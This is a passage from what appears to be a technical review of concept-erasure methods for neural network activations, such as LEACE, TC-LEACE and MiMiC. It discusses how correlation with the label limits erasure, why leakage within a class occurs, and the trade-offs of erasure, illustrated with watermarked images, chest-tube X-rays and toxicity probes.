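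Suppose some units hold an encrypted message that records whether the image has a watermark. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can distinguish the messages of watermarked images from those of clean ones in any feasible amount of time. Every practical probe would perform at chance and kernel tests would detect no difference, but someone with the key could still read whether the watermark was there. The researcher could delete the whole message, but that would also erase any information it held about the cardboard box.

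The two-unit code is a very weak version of this. Unit *v* holds the watermark signal scrambled by a random key, but unit *u* holds the key, so a small network can learn to decode the signal.

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce anything like strong encryption. In the toy networks of Fel and colleagues, training strengthened the nonlinear code only when a later layer could learn to decode it, and gradient-based training would have great difficulty learning to break a cipher. A reader without the key could not use the message either. The worst case is therefore a reason to doubt that any method can offer a general guarantee, but not a reason to expect that ordinary watermarks can't be erased.

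A researcher who knows exactly how a watermark was added may be able to remove it from the photograph before passing the photograph to the network, which avoids having to find the watermark in the activations. Removing a chest tube from an X-ray is harder because the tube hides part of the image and comes with other signs of treatment.

### The limit set by correlation with the label

An activation that perfectly predicts a label correlated with an artifact cannot be independent of the artifact, even with unlimited computing power to erase it, because the label itself helps predict the artifact.

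Suppose 80 of 100 watermarked images show cartons, and 20 of 100 clean images do. A perfect classifier answers "carton" for exactly these 100 images. Someone who sees only its answers can guess with 80% accuracy which images have a watermark, even if the classifier never used the watermark.

If the activation were independent of the watermark, any classifier reading it would have to answer "carton" equally often in both groups. Here is the best it could do if it gave that answer for half of each group:

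| | Watermarked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Cartons labelled "carton" | 50 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Other images labelled "carton" | 0 of 20 | 30 of 80 |
| All images labelled "carton" | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The classifier misses 30 cartons and wrongly labels 30 other images, so its accuracy is 70%. Any other common rate between 20% and 80% gives the same total number of errors, and rates outside that range give more.

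Akbari and colleagues saw a large loss under a similar correlation. They removed race from tweets until a probe's accuracy on race was 55%. Sentiment accuracy was still 74.5% when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, but it fell to 57.8% when each sentiment class was 80% one race and 20% the other. They attribute the drop to biased estimates of the dependence. But full independence would limit even a perfect sentiment classifier to 70% accuracy on data with the same correlation, so better estimates could not have prevented all of the loss.

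#### Why leakage within a class can be unavoidable

In the carton example, the classifier's answer alone gives no information about whether an image has a watermark, but it does when combined with the true class. Every carton that the classifier misses has a watermark, and every non-carton image that it calls a carton has no watermark.

He and colleagues proved in November 2026 that this is unavoidable. Suppose the answers reveal nothing about the watermark within either class. The classifier must then answer "carton" for the same share of cartons, *h*₁, whether or not they have a watermark, and for the same share of other images, *h*₀. The overall rates for watermarked and clean images are

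0.8h₁ + 0.2h₀ and 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₀

and their difference is 0.6(h₁ − h₀). The overall rates can be equal only if h₁ = h₀, which would mean that the answers reveal nothing about the class.

The factor 0.6 is the share of watermarked images that show cartons minus the share of clean images that do. If this difference is not zero, an activation that is independent of the artifact but still contains information about the class must also contain information about the artifact within at least one class. The same conflict is known from research on fair classification. He and colleagues also proved the linear version mentioned earlier, which concerns only averages.

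Leakage within a class can also occur without this conflict. If a watermark shifts cartons in one direction and other images in another, deleting LEACE's single direction will leave some of the shift in at least one class, even if watermarks and cartons are uncorrelated. Leakage is also possible when the remaining code is fully independent of the watermark. If unit *u* in the two-unit code recorded the class, no one could learn anything about the watermark from unit *v* alone, but anyone who also knew the class could work it out.

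He and colleagues therefore propose TC-LEACE, which removes the artifact's linear signal within each class but allows the association that the class itself explains. For two classes, this takes at most two directions. The same edit applies to every image, so using it doesn't require knowing an image's class. On the New Zealand X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. Within each diagnosis, information about the tubes stayed within a preset margin of the level after LEACE. Like LEACE, it offers no guarantee against nonlinear readers.

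### Whether full erasure is the right goal

There is a strong argument against erasing all artifact information from a classifier with one known task, because its output can be correlated with an artifact without relying on it. An accurate detector of collapsed lungs flags patients with chest tubes more often, but adding or removing only the tube should not change its output.

The New Zealand X-rays show how harmful full independence could be. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 show a collapsed lung, compared with 1,943 of the 17,814 without one. A detector that was perfect on images without tubes would flag 10.9% of them. If it had to flag the same share of images with tubes, it would flag only about 155 and miss almost 1,100 of the 1,253 collapsed lungs. Raising the rate for images without tubes to the 88% that is correct for images with tubes would instead cause more than 13,000 false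 alarms. Removing the detector's reliance on tubes does not require these missed cases or false alarms.

Researchers can also train a predictor directly to be robust to changes in a protected attribute, by penalising certain differences in its outputs. Saillenfest and Lemberger contrast this approach with erasure, which they chose because they assume the later task is unknown.

The argument is much weaker when other people will reuse the activations. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares X-ray activations so that others can train detectors for collapsed lungs. A chest tube reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Another hospital could use its own patients' records to train a probe for tubes, then apply it to other patients' activations. The first hospital's classifier ignoring tubes would not prevent this, because the second hospital would train its own probe.

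Someone who knows how an edit works may be able to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on a language model's activations for toxic and non-toxic prompts. MiMiC, an edit that matches the averages and covariances of the two groups, reduced a new probe's accuracy at detecting toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%. After they reversed the edit, a new probe reached 84.9%. Their own edit passes the activations through a smaller code and has no exact inverse. A probe still reached 77.1% after it, compared with 71.4% from the topic of the prompt alone, so this edit also left some information about toxicity.

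In the hospital example, recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis, which already reveals a lot about who has a tube. Full independence may therefore be the wrong target, even with unknown readers. A more sensible aim is for the activations to reveal nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis does. This avoids the conflict with the label, but it is still hard to achieve against nonlinear readers. It also requires knowing what the activations are for, since a hospital that shares them for many tasks has no single diagnosis to use as the baseline.
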